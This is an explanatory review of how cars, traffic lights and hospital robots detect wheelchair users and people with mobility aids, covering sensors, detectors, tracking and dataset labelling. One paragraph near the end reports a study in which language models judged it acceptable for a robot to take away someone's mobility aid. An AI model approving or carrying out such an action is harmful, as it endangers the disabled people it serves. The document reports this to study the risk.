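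With so few points, a lidar can detect an object without showing what it is. *MODISSA* reports that obstacles and movement remain detectable at longer distances, but objects become increasingly difficult to classify. It all but rules out a 16-beam lidar for classification at long range. A 2D lidar records even less, and *DROW* (2016), a detector for 2D lidar data, often confused walking frames with wheelchairs.

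### Canes and crutches

A cane is about two centimetres thick. In the camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, it is narrower than one pixel beyond 24 metres, so its colour blends into the background. At 50 metres, two or three of the 64-beam lidar's beams cross the height of the cane, but each beam's measurements are 16 centimetres apart, so most sweeps will not hit the cane squarely.

A detector that overlooks a cane can still find the person using it as an ordinary pedestrian, because they are upright and on foot. But the vehicle then has less reason to expect that they will walk slowly or stop halfway. A walking frame changes the person's outline more than a cane does, because it is wider and covers part of the legs.

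### When something hides the legs

Wheels, a frame or a blanket can hide a wheelchair user's legs, and a companion can hide them from behind. The largest relevant experiment concerns people on foot. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street images that Braun and colleagues recorded from a car in 31 European cities. Five of the detectors specialized in pedestrians, and the other three were versions of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12, including one with further training on pedestrians. Every pedestrian was more than 60 pixels tall and had labels for 17 points on the body, such as the left ankle or right shoulder, and for whether each point was visible.

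The researchers measured fairness with the equal opportunity difference (EOD):

EOD = miss rate of the smaller group − miss rate of the larger group

The measure equals the gap between the two groups' recall, or detection rate. If a detector misses 40 per cent of people with a hidden left ankle and 18 per cent of people with a visible one, the difference is 22 percentage points. The measure leaves out false alarms because they don't belong to either group.

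At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5 per cent of pedestrians on average. Hiding a point on the lower body (an ankle, knee or hip) went with a miss rate 21.1 points higher. For the upper body the gap was 12.2 points, and for the head 4.7. The gaps for posture and viewing angle were smaller than those for hidden points on the upper or lower body:

| Group that detectors missed more often | Compared with | Average gap |
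|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Elbows straight | An elbow strongly bent | 4.9 points |

The gaps hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people taller than 110 pixels, so small, distant pedestrians do not explain them. But the gaps varied greatly between detectors. Cascade R-CNN, a model specialised for detecting pedestrians, missed 5.6 per cent of people overall, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 6.4 points. The larger YOLOv12 model missed 18.9 per cent overall, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 32.9 points. The images evidently contained enough information for a good detector to find most of these people even with their legs out of view.

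A parked car that covers someone's ankles often covers their knees and hips as well. The study did not separate these effects, so we cannot conclude that hidden ankles alone cause the whole gap. The scoring rule may also add to it. EuroCity's annotators drew boxes around the estimated full body, including the hidden part. If a car hides the lower 60 per cent of a person and the detector draws a tight box around the rest, the IoU is at most 0.4. The study required 0.5, so it would have counted that person as missed.

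The study did not test wheelchair users, whom EuroCity Persons labels as riders, along with cyclists, rather than as pedestrians. Any conclusion about them is therefore an inference, and the evidence is mixed. A chair that hides the legs should make detection harder. But a seated person has bent knees, and often bent elbows, and detectors found pedestrians with bent limbs more easily. Among pedestrians, bent knees mostly indicate walking, so that advantage may not apply to someone sitting.

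*WheelPose* (Huang, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It tested a widely used network, which draws a box around each person and locates the joints, on 2,464 images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. When the person faced the camera, the network placed the joints well, much as it would for anyone sitting down. When the person turned away and the chair covered part of the body, it sometimes placed their legs on the wheels or on an elbow. It missed some wheelchair users completely and cut off parts of others' bodies. Its AP for boxes was 71.5 per cent at an IoU of 0.5 but only 28.5 per cent at 0.75, which suggests it often detected the person but drew the box inaccurately.

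Huang and colleagues then trained the network further on computer-generated wheelchair users. On the same test images, its AP, averaged over the usual ten IoU thresholds, rose from 35.2 to 69.5 per cent, and from about 3 to 60 per cent for people of medium size in the image. The images had therefore contained much of the necessary information, but the network had not learned to use it. The test had no comparison group of people on foot, so it cannot show whether wheelchair users were harder to detect than anyone else.

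Legs are also hard to locate at close range. In *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) marked the joints of people in 6,846 images of wheelchair use from fixed cameras in one room. The images contain 8,324 labelled figures, but the whole collection has only 46 participants, so the same people appear many times. The best of ten pose networks, none trained on these images, located 99 per cent of hips closely enough to count as correct, but only 89 to 90 per cent of knees, ankles and heads. The weakest located 71 to 73 per cent of knees and ankles. Lamsal and colleagues think occlusion is the likely reason. The wheelchair can't be the only cause, because heads were about as difficult to locate as legs.

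Measuring occlusion is unreliable. When two annotators judged how much of each wheelchair was hidden in 102 of Ahmed and colleagues' photographs, their agreement was 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed completely on whether someone was sitting in the chair.

### Gliding instead of stepping

A pedestrian's legs swing back and forth while the body moves steadily ahead. A radar can record this as a spread of speeds around the speed of the body, called a micro-Doppler signature, and some systems use it to recognise pedestrians. A person in a powered wheelchair glides, so most of the reflection has a single speed, as it would from a small vehicle. In a manual wheelchair, the arms and wheels add their own pattern, but software trained only on walking may not recognise it.

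A camera detector that works on single frames can pick up on a stride without measuring motion, because legs that are apart make a distinctive shape. This may partly explain why Khoshkdahan and colleagues' detectors more often missed people whose legs were straight and close together. Many people on crutches swing both legs forward at once and could look similar, though the researchers didn't compare them.

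Gliding also removes a clue that helps predict when someone will move. A pedestrian at the kerb often shifts weight or lifts a foot before stepping out. A powered wheelchair can start moving with no visible change in the user's body except a hand moving the joystick.

### A companion, or a parked car

When someone pushes a wheelchair, a camera in front or behind records two people in nearly the same part of the image. Suppose the companion's bounding box is 0.5 metres wide and 1.75 high, and the wheelchair user's is 0.65 wide and 1.3 high. If the boxes share the same centre line and ground level, their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.61. Non-maximum suppression would delete the lower-confidence box if its IoU limit were 0.5, but would keep both if the limit were 0.7. The boxes overlap much less from the side, so this problem should be rarer when the pair crosses in front of the car than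 when they travel along the road ahead of it.

Parked cars hide more of a seated person than a standing one. Above the roof of a car about 1.45 metres high, the head of a 1.75-metre adult is still visible, but a wheelchair user with a seated height of 1.3 metres is hidden except for anything that shows through the windows. Behind a bonnet one metre high, the top 75 centimetres of the standing adult are visible, compared with 30 centimetres of the wheelchair user. At 20 metres, those visible portions are 45 and 18 pixels tall in the image.

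Mounting the sensor higher doesn't help much. From a sensor two metres above the road, the line of sight over the roof of a car 20 metres away drops only about four centimetres before it reaches a wheelchair user 1.5 metres behind the car, so the user is still hidden.

A wheelchair user also comes out from behind the parked car feet first. Their footrests may be half a metre ahead of their head and chest, so at one metre per second the chair enters the lane half a second before their upper body comes into view. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. If a companion is pushing the chair, the detector may detect the companion's head above the parked car much earlier, while the wheelchair user is still hidden.

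### Recording heat instead of light

At night an ordinary camera depends on street lamps and headlights, but a thermal camera works without them because it records heat as infrared radiation. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026) published 4,000 pairs of colour and infrared images in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset* to test how much infrared helps driver-assistance systems. They collected the images while driving around Grenoble, France, in all seasons and at temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C. Annotators used nine classes (person, car, truck, bus, bicycle, motorcycle, train, animal and construction machine), with none for wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

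Arbez and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv8n, separately on infrared and colour images. On their own test images, its AP for people at an IoU of 0.5 was 60 per cent with infrared and 51 per cent with colour. The gap was much larger on LLVIP, a set of surveillance images taken mostly at night, where the scores were 77 and 34 per cent. Infrared did better even though the infrared images had about a quarter as many pixels.

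The comparison may understate the benefit of infrared, because annotators labelled each type of image separately and marked only the people they could make out in it. If a person was invisible in a dark colour image, missing them did not lower the colour detector's score. But the training data matters as well as the sensor. When the researchers trained on four collections together, including LLVIP, colour reached 97 per cent on the LLVIP test and infrared 96.

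Thermal images lack colour and fine texture and usually have lower resolution. Contrast also falls on hot days, when the surroundings approach body temperature. Using the same geometry as above, Arbez and colleagues calculate that a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres is 29 pixels tall on one of their infrared sensors and 41 on the other. A wheelchair user 1.3 metres high would be 21 pixels tall on the first and 30 on the second.

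Thermal imaging should help more with finding a person in the dark than with recognising their mobility aid. A metal wheelchair or crutch that has been outdoors for a while is close to air temperature, so it can fade into the background while the user stands out. A two-centimetre cane is also narrower than a pixel beyond about 16 metres on the coarser sensor.

A detector can still recognise the aid from nearby. In *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) mounted eight thermal cameras on poles at a road junction so that the traffic lights could give some people more time to cross. They labelled 11,196 images from all four seasons with 12 classes. Five are people with a wheelchair, walking frame, crutches, walking stick or white cane. The other seven are people without restrictions, people with luggage, a pushchair, a bicycle, a trolley or a dog,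 and cars. They drew one box around each person and their aid, because they expected the relative position of the two to help the detector.

Ni and colleagues' adapted version of YOLOv8 reached an AP of 89.1 per cent over all classes and 71.5 per cent for small objects, compared with 88.1 and 69.6 per cent for the unmodified version. They give no separate scores for the classes, so the results don't show whether wheelchair users were easier or harder to detect than others. The detector probably didn't fail on them completely, because AP normally gives each class equal weight, and the other eleven classes would have had to average 97 per cent to make up for it. The researchers did not test colour cameras at the junction. The training and test images came from the same eight cameras, so the detector might do worse elsewhere.

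The researchers also measured whether people got enough time to cross. Once the detector finds someone with a walking impairment on the crossing, the controller can extend the green phase by up to six seconds. It has to keep the light green until the person has left, but its small computer handles all eight cameras and processes a frame from each only about every 0.36 seconds. Only 32.3 per cent of crossings got enough time when the controller ended the extension after a single frame without a detection, compared with 95.4 per cent when it waited for two such frames in a row.

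A detector can have a high AP and still produce that first result because a crossing involves many frames. If someone takes 11 seconds to cross, the detector has about 30 chances to miss them. Even at a miss rate of 3 per cent per frame, about 60 per cent of crossings would include at least one miss, assuming the misses are independent.

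## Detecting mobility aids from hospital and service robots

Ni and colleagues' traffic-light detector had separate classes for mobility aids because some people need longer to cross. Developers of indoor robots had introduced such classes years earlier for a similar reason. A car mainly has to avoid hitting people, but a hospital robot that guides visitors to a treatment room also has to identify those who can't use the stairs.

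### Why hospitals and care homes came first

Robots in hospitals and care facilities meet many people with mobility aids. *DROW*, the 2D lidar detector that often confused walking frames with wheelchairs, came out of a project for a service robot in an elderly care facility. Its developers, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Hermans and Bastian Leibe of RWTH Aachen University, concentrated on wheelchairs and walking frames because these aids change a person's appearance, which made existing detectors less reliable, and because people who use them find it harder to get out of a robot's way.

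*Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes work at the University of Freiburg on a robot that would make deliveries and guide patients. The researchers wanted it to adapt to the person it was guiding, for example by changing its speed and path for someone with a walking frame.

Privacy influenced the choice of sensor. A laser scan or depth image reveals much less about who someone is than a colour photograph. The Freiburg team designed its first system for depth images alone and recorded some hospital scenes only in depth. The Aachen team filmed in colour to help with labelling, but for privacy reasons could not publish the video.

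Researchers at TU Ilmenau tried this before either team, publishing a detector for walking aids in 2014. Their *People detection in 2D laser range data* contains scans from a rehabilitation centre and a home, but the scenes show only one wheelchair or walking frame at a time. The Aachen team needed more varied data because it wanted a neural network to learn the shapes from scratch.

### How DROW finds a wheelchair in a laser scan

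The Aachen robot carried its lidar about 37 centimetres above the floor. At that height the laser hits the wheels of a wheelchair and the shins of the person in it, but nothing above the knees. The lidar measured 450 distances at half-degree steps roughly 13 times a second.

The number of laser points on a wheelchair depends heavily on distance. If it is 1.2 metres long and side-on, it gets about 46 points at 3 metres but only 14 at 10 metres. A network that processed the raw scan would have to learn a different pattern for every distance. *DROW* avoids this in five steps:

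1. Around every laser point, the program cuts out a window 1.66 metres wide. For a point at distance r, the window spans an angle of 2 × sin⁻¹(1.66 ÷ 2r). This is 32° (about 64 measurements) at 3 metres and 9.5° (about 19) at 10 metres.
2. It converts each window to exactly 48 values, subtracts the distance of the central point, and clips anything much nearer or further away. A wheelchair now produces a similar pattern at any distance, and the wall behind it has little influence.
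3. A neural network estimates whether the window belongs to a wheelchair, a walking frame or the background. It also estimates how far away the object's centre is and in which direction. For a point on the left wheel, the centre might be 30 centimetres to the right.
4. Each point votes for its estimated centre on a grid of 10-centimetre squares. Wheelchair and walking-frame votes go into a shared grid as well as one for each class.
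5. The program smooths the shared grid and reports an object at each peak, with the class that has the most votes there. This prevents it from reporting a wheelchair and a walking frame in the same place.

When the researchers left out the conversion to 48 values, the detector correctly labelled almost no walking frames. It still found mobility aids reasonably well when they ignored the class, so it was probably mistaking the frames for wheelchairs. The researchers considered finding an aid more important than classifying it, and also scored the complete detector without regard to class. On that measure, it did about as well as on wheelchairs alone.

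The data came from just over ten hours of recordings in the care facility. The researchers labelled 24,012 of 464,013 scans, producing 22,020 wheelchair labels and 2,847 walking-frame labels. Each label marks one sighting, so the same wheelchair can be labelled hundreds of times. Some recordings show everyday life among flower pots, furniture and rolling beds. To make sure the robot recorded enough mobility aids, one person also kept moving around with a wheelchair or walking frame.

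The test scans came from a part of the building that the training data did not include. The detector also clearly outperformed TU Ilmenau's own detector on the university's rehabilitation scans, which a similar robot had recorded in another building. At least some of what it had learned therefore carried over to new places.

### Why a leg detector fails on a seated person

Most earlier programs for 2D lidar detected people by finding their legs. They grouped neighbouring laser points into clusters, picked out those about the size and shape of a leg, and matched them in pairs, each pair counting as one person. Many also tracked the clusters over time, because walking legs move in a recognisable way.

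A person in a wheelchair doesn't fit these rules. Their shins stay side by side and don't swing, and the wheels, frame and footrests add other lidar points around them. The robot still detects an obstacle and can avoid hitting it, but its software has no basis for classifying the obstacle as a person who might move.

In *Deep Person Detection in 2D Range Data* (2018), Beyer, Hermans and colleagues point out that long coats, dresses and saris cause the same problem. Distance also makes legs harder to detect. At 7 metres, a laser that measures every half degree has points about 6 centimetres apart, so a leg often gets no more than two, while the best leg tracker they tested needed at least three. Even after retraining, that tracker detected almost nobody beyond 7 metres and never found more than about 75 per cent of people. The extended version of DROW could find up to 95 per cent, though with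 more false alarms.

For this version, Beyer and colleagues added 28,984 labels for people on foot to the care-home scans. Someone pushing a walking frame got two labels, one for the person and one for the frame, while a seated wheelchair user got only a wheelchair label. They scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision (AP), and accepted any detection within half a metre of the labelled centre:

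| Class | Training labels | Score from a single scan | Score with earlier scans added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | 14,455 | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Walking frame | 2,047 | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| Person on foot | 23,906 | 59.4% | 68.1% |

People on foot probably had the lowest scores because of the sensor. At shin height, a wheelchair is a large object with a distinctive outline, while a pedestrian is one or two small blobs. Annotators could also pick out wheelchairs fairly easily, but often had to follow a blob through 100 scans before they were sure it was a person. A shortage of examples cannot explain the ranking, because people on foot had the most training labels.

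Adding earlier scans improved detection most for walking frames and hardly at all for wheelchairs. The program keeps each window at a fixed place in the room and corrects for the robot's turning, so the network can learn how the pattern in the window changes from scan to scan.

In *DR-SPAAM*, Jia, Hermans and Leibe (2020) used the same data to build a successor that carries information forward from one scan to the next instead of reprocessing old scans. It was about four times as fast and detected people on foot more accurately. They ignored the wheelchair and walking-frame labels, although they expected the method to work for those classes too. Seated wheelchair users have no "person" label in this collection, so they are treated as background unless the training program specifically excludes them. A network trained with them as background learns not to report them, and any it does report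 count as false alarms in testing.

### From a depth image to a person with crutches

The Freiburg robot had a depth camera one metre above the floor, which gave Vasquez and colleagues a view of the whole body. Their system processes each depth image to distinguish five classes: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people being pushed in wheelchairs, people with crutches, and people with walking frames.

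The program first turns the pixels into points in space. It finds the flat surface that fits the floor and removes it, which separates people and furniture that the floor had connected. It then groups nearby points into clusters.

A cluster may cover only part of a body, so the program lays five rectangles over it. The first is 1.75 metres high and 0.4 metres wide, for a pedestrian or for someone with crutches or a walking frame seen from the front. Two wider versions, about 0.67 and 0.93 metres, fit people with crutches or frames seen from the side and a companion pushing a wheelchair. The last two, for wheelchair users, are about 1.3 metres high. The program shifts each rectangle sideways to several positions, in case the cluster is not centred on the person.

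This produces about 450 candidate regions per image. A neural network called Fast R-CNN scores every region for each class and adjusts the region's edges. Each cluster of regions is then assigned the most frequent class among them. This assumes that a cluster holds at most one person, or one pair with a wheelchair, and it can fail when people stand close together.

The usual alternative at the time was to slide the rectangles across the whole image, which gave about 29,000 regions and took 297 milliseconds per image. The clustering method took 43 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate, with a mean AP of 65.0 per cent against 63.7. The camera delivered an image every 67 milliseconds, so only the clustering method could keep up.

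A Kalman filter then tracks each person. It predicts their next position from their last position and speed, and corrects the prediction when a matching detection arrives. If someone is hidden behind another person, the filter keeps predicting without detections, and its uncertainty grows. The system deletes the track once the uncertainty is too large.

### Keeping track of the class

The network often assigned the wrong class. It labelled 31.7 per cent of people with walking frames and 23.8 per cent of people with crutches as pedestrians. It labelled a further 26.8 per cent of people with crutches as people pushing a wheelchair.

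Vasquez and colleagues therefore gave each track a hidden Markov model, which treats the person's real class as unknown and the network's output as an unreliable reading of it. The model stores a probability for each class and updates it with every image:

new probability of a class ∝ P(reading, if the person is in that class) × predicted probability of that class

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. The predicted probability is almost the same as the previous one, with a small allowance for real changes, such as a patient switching from crutches to a wheelchair. The probabilities of the readings come from the network's record of errors on labelled images. The researchers preferred this to the network's own confidence scores, which were too high.

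Suppose, in an example with two classes, that the system gives a 90 per cent probability that someone has a walking frame, and the network now labels them a pedestrian. The measured error rate is 31.7 per cent. Suppose also that the network correctly labels pedestrians 85 per cent of the time and that people change class between images with a probability of 1 per cent.

- Predicted probability of a walking frame: 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.892, which leaves 0.108 for a pedestrian.
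- Multiplied by the probability of the reading: 0.892 × 0.317 = 0.283 for a walking frame, and 0.108 × 0.85 = 0.092 for a pedestrian.
- Rescaled: 0.283 ÷ (0.283 + 0.092) ≈ 0.75.

The system still thinks that the person has a walking frame, but is less sure. The table continues the example, assuming also that the network reports "walking frame" for 60 per cent of people who have one and 5 per cent of pedestrians:

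| Network's reading | Probability of walking frame | Probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Before the example starts | 90% | 10% |
| "Pedestrian" | 75% | 25% |
| "Pedestrian" again | 53% | 47% |
| "Pedestrian" a third time | 29% | 71% |
| "Walking frame" | 84% | 16% |

One correct reading outweighs several wrong ones, because the network rarely detects a walking frame when there is none. But at 15 images a second, the three wrong readings take only a fifth of a second. The model also treats errors as independent, which is optimistic, because when someone walks away from the robot, their body may hide the frame for several seconds. The model can then give the wrong class a probability close to 1.

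The model treats misses similarly. If the network doesn't report a person who should be in view, the model counts this as a reading of "background", and it deletes the track once background becomes likely enough. The tracker can therefore keep a track through a short gap in detections, but it eventually drops someone the detector keeps missing.

### Easiest alone, hardest with a companion

The team published the MobilityAids dataset, which contains over 17,000 labelled images from a university building in Freiburg and a hospital in Frankfurt. In *Deep 3D perception of people and their mobility aids*, Kollmitz, Eitel and colleagues (2019) then replaced the clusters and rectangles with Faster R-CNN, a network that finds its own candidate regions. They also trained it to estimate from the image how far away each person was, so the system could work with either colour or depth images. Kollmitz's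 doctoral thesis, *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments* (2021), gives the detailed results.

The score tables identify the classes only by pictograms. These appear to follow the order in which the thesis lists the classes elsewhere, and *YoloV5 Wheelchair detector*, a blog post about training a newer detector on the same data, uses that order too. The AP at an IoU of 0.5 is then:

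| Class | 2017 system, depth | Faster R-CNN, depth | Faster R-CNN, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 73.0% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Person in a wheelchair | 89.6% | 96.6% | 98.8% |
| Wheelchair with someone pushing | 39.5% | 84.9% | 95.0% |
| Person with crutches | 66.9% | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| Person with a walking frame | 54.9% | 68.6% | 98.5% |

Unaccompanied wheelchair users had the highest score in every column, ahead of pedestrians. In the 2017 system, wheelchair users with a companion behind them had the lowest score, partly because the system assigned only one class to each cluster. When Kollmitz later allowed the same system to report several classes per cluster, the score for these pairs rose to 51.8 per cent and the mean over all classes rose from 65.0 to 74.1 per cent.

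Wheelchair users were the easiest group to detect both in these results and in the care-home scans, although the two used different sensors. In both cases, the researchers had collected many examples of wheelchairs and given them their own class. The detectors also worked indoors over a few metres, where a wheelchair's outline is large and mostly complete. These conditions may not hold for a car whose camera is 50 metres away and whose network was trained on few examples of wheelchairs.

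Using depth images instead of colour to protect privacy lowered the score most for people with walking frames, by 30 points, probably because depth cameras often fail to measure thin metal tubes. The depth and colour scores are not perfectly comparable, because the colour images also include people beyond the depth camera's range of about 8 metres.

A detector can draw a correct box around a person and still misjudge how far away they are. When Kollmitz counted only detections whose distance was right to within half a metre, the colour version's average precision for pedestrians fell from 93.5 to 84.3 per cent. The stricter test is the relevant one for a robot that plans its path around people.

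The gain from tracking depended on the detector. Vasquez and colleagues tested tracking on four video sequences in which people often blocked one another from view, and the labels included the hidden people. Tracking raised recall from 64.8 to 73.3 per cent, so the system still missed more than a quarter of the labelled people. In the later system, tracking raised recall by almost four points with colour images. With depth images, it mainly improved precision and left recall about the same.

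### Guiding people to the lift

The Freiburg researchers tested the 2017 system on a robot that waited near the entrance of their building and guided visitors to a professor's office. It led pedestrians to the stairs and everyone with a mobility aid to the lift. It set off only after at least four seconds had passed and its confidence in the visitor's class was above 90 per cent.

The robot identified the right class in all thirteen runs with people from the laboratory, five with pedestrians and two with each of the other classes. Some people had to change position first because they stood too close or outside the area the robot observed. Thirteen successes do not rule out a fairly high error rate. A system that misidentified the class one time in five would still complete thirteen runs without an error about once in 18 attempts.

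Kollmitz repeated the test with the colour version and pointed the camera backwards, so that it faced the person following the robot. The robot started at 0.2 metres per second for people with mobility aids and 0.4 for pedestrians, then adjusted to the follower's pace. It identified the right class in all twenty runs, and its class estimate was correct in 92.9 per cent of individual images. In three runs it lost track of the followers, a pedestrian in one and a pair with a wheelchair in the other two, because they came too close to the camera. The robot was programmed to continue to the destination without them when this happened.

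These runs tested assistance rather than safety. The camera faced backwards, so the robot used a separate laser scanner to avoid obstacles. A missed detection could therefore leave someone behind but would not normally cause a collision. The participants in the second test were all young and healthy. Kollmitz had asked them beforehand to keep their distance from the robot, and they were fit enough to keep up with it. Someone who depends on a walking frame may find it harder to step back or speed up.

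In the 2017 test, accuracy also dropped notably for people very near the camera. These failures would matter more for safety, because a collision is most likely at close range. Processing time matters less when a robot moves at half a metre per second, since it travels about 2 centimetres in 43 milliseconds and 15 centimetres in 297 milliseconds.

Kollmitz did not expect detection to prevent every contact. Another part of the thesis describes a robot with a force sensor between its base and outer shell, which lets it detect and respond to a push or collision from any direction.

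### What has replaced these systems

General-purpose detectors have replaced the methods based on clusters and rectangles. In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on their outdoor images from Montréal. The best three were YOLOX, Deformable DETR (a transformer-based design) and Faster R-CNN, which the Freiburg team had already adopted in 2019. With labelled images of mobility aids, a developer can now train such a detector in a few hours on one graphics card.

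Many newer robots still use detectors with no class for mobility aids. *An Efficient LiDAR-Camera Fusion Network for Multi-Class 3D Dynamic Object Detection* (2025) describes a detector that runs on a robotic wheelchair with a camera and a 16-beam lidar. Its developers labelled 2,600 pedestrians and 1,302 cyclists in 1,211 outdoor scenes, but no wheelchair users. *Look Further* (2026) presents a delivery robot for residential buildings. Its only lidar is a 2D model, chosen to save money, and its person detector combines the laser data with images from several cameras.

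Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, are not limited to a fixed list of classes. A developer could ask whether the person ahead is using a walking frame without first collecting labelled images of walking frames. In *Vision–Language Model for Fall Detection in Socially Assistive Robotics* (2026), this approach detected a high share of falls with a few false alarms. Other programs were 97.5 to 100 per cent accurate, but they had to locate the person's joints first.

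An answer in words doesn't tell the robot exactly where someone is or how fast they are moving. Large models also need more computing power than many robots have, as *Enhancing Lightweight Vision Language Models through Group Competitive Learning* (2026) points out. Developers therefore have to combine them with faster programs. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies five ways to connect a model's reasoning to a robot's planning and control.

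*Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026) describes how Avride's delivery robots already use vision-language models in the cloud as a safety net. A cloud model depends on a network connection, so it is better suited to tasks that can wait a moment than to emergency stops. To detect mobility aids, a robot could track everyone with a fast detector and query the larger model about each person only occasionally. It could then treat the result as another measurement in a class filter like Freiburg's.

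A model that recognises a wheelchair may still misjudge what its user can do. *VLAN* (2026) tests whether models can give directions that suit different kinds of traveller. For a wheelchair user, the model has to judge whether a route is wide enough and its surface stable. Llama 3.2 Vision, a small model from 2024, succeeded on 55.8 per cent of routes for a traveller without an impairment but only 7.5 per cent for a wheelchair user. Current frontier models are far stronger, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves. *CapNav* (2026) sets a similar task inside buildings.

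Language models have also made bad decisions about mobility aids. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested whether four models would rate various harmful tasks as acceptable for a robot. In one set of trials, the only harmful task that all four rated as acceptable was taking away someone's mobility aid by moving it into a corner. The models are old now, but the example shows that a robot could detect a walking frame perfectly and still move it out of its owner's reach.

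Recent trials in care settings have mostly measured things other than detection. Qiu et al. (2026) reviewed 22 studies of robots and software agents that use language models in the care of patients and older adults, looking at how developers integrated the models, what users reported and which health outcomes the studies measured. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025) took place in a hospital geriatric unit, but it evaluated a language model rather than a person detector. The 2016 care-home recordings are still the closest of these studies to a test of detection with real users. They include residents' own wheelchairs in everyday scenes, but an unknown share of the labels comes from the one person who kept moving around for the robot.

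## How dataset labels include, merge or leave out wheelchair users

The Aachen and Freiburg teams gave wheelchair users their own class, and their detectors found them easily. Street-image datasets for driverless cars rarely have such a class. Dataset organisers have to tell annotators how to label the box around a wheelchair user. Their instructions affect what a detector learns and whether anyone can later measure how often it misses wheelchair users.

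### Four labelling choices

Suppose a test contains 1,000 people, 20 of them in wheelchairs. A detector finds 950 of the 980 other pedestrians and 12 of the 20 wheelchair users. The recall in the results then depends on the labels:

| Label for wheelchair users | Recall in the results |
|---|---|
| Void | 96.9% for pedestrians, no figure for wheelchair users |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | 96.2% for pedestrians |
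| A class of their own | 96.9% for pedestrians, 60% for wheelchair users |
| Person and wheelchair labelled separately | 96.2% for people, and another figure for wheelchairs as objects |

The third row assumes that the detector also gives all 12 people the right class.

Training and scoring programs ignore objects labelled void. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) describes this for street images with a label on every pixel. The paper's training program skips void pixels, so they produce no gradient and the network learns nothing from them. Other programs delete void objects from the list of labels. This is worse for wheelchair users, because the network then learns to treat them as background and not report them, as can happen with the care-home scans.

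Merging wheelchair users into "pedestrian" trains the network to detect them and lets it use what it has learned about heads and shoulders from everyone else. But nobody can then see how often it misses them. In the example, finding all 20 wheelchair users would raise recall from 96.2 to 97.0 per cent. Finding eight more of the 30 other pedestrians the detector misses would raise it by the same amount, and is probably easier because there are more examples to learn from.

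A separate class makes the failure visible and gives wheelchair users the same weight as all other pedestrians combined in a score averaged over classes. But the detector must also get the class right, often after training on very few examples. In some designs the class scores must add up to 1, which can cause new misses. For example, such a detector might split a total score of 0.90 for a person into 0.48 for "pedestrian" and 0.42 for "wheelchair user". With a threshold of 0.5, it discards both, whereas a merged class would have scored 0.90. Developers can avoid this by adding up the scores of all the person classes before applying the threshold.

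Annotators can also draw one box around the person and another around the wheelchair. The person then gets the same class label as everyone else, and the wheelchair is labeled as an object, like a bicycle. A researcher can estimate recall for wheelchair users by selecting the people whose boxes overlap a wheelchair's, although this also includes companions and anyone standing next to an empty chair. If the person's box leaves out the footrests and wheels, a planner that keeps its distance only from people could pass too close to the chair.

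### What the street collections do

nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, does have a wheelchair class. Its annotators sorted objects into 23 classes, and the full name of this one, "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", puts it under pedestrians. The organisers' detection benchmark, however, uses only ten classes. Below are the counts from a data card called *NuScenes Dataset*, with the treatment that the collection's own paper, *nuScenes*, gives each class. Dividing the card's count of lidar points by its count of boxes gives the third column.

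| Class | Boxes | Lidar points per box | In the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 10 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 15 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 5 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller (pushchair) | 1,072 | 8 | Void |
| Police officer | 727 | 13 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 24 | Void |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 22 | Void |

Wheelchairs account for 0.04 per cent of the 1.17 million boxes. The organisers say they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Rarity alone doesn't explain why they removed wheelchairs, because they kept children, construction workers and police officers, who also fall below 10,000, presumably because these groups look like other people on foot.

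The paper mentions that the scoring program ignores bicycle racks, but it mentions no such rule for wheelchairs, so a detector that reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian is probably marked as giving a false alarm. Merging wheelchair users into the pedestrian class would have avoided this, but the score would have revealed little more about how well the detector finds them, since they would make up only 0.23 per cent of the merged class.

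The 503 boxes also represent far fewer than 503 people. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators labelled two frames per second. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so one person can account for about 40 boxes, and as few as 13 people could account for all of them. The wheelchair boxes contain more than twice as many lidar points as the adults' boxes, which fits the earlier calculation that a wheelchair's width makes up for its user's lower height. But if the boxes represent only a few dozen people, those people may have happened to be closer to the car.

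The wheelchair-user class in nuScenes is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues list nuScenes among datasets that don't distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids. Even the nuScenes data card describes wheelchair use as "not explicitly categorized", although it gives a count of wheelchair-user bounding boxes several pages earlier.

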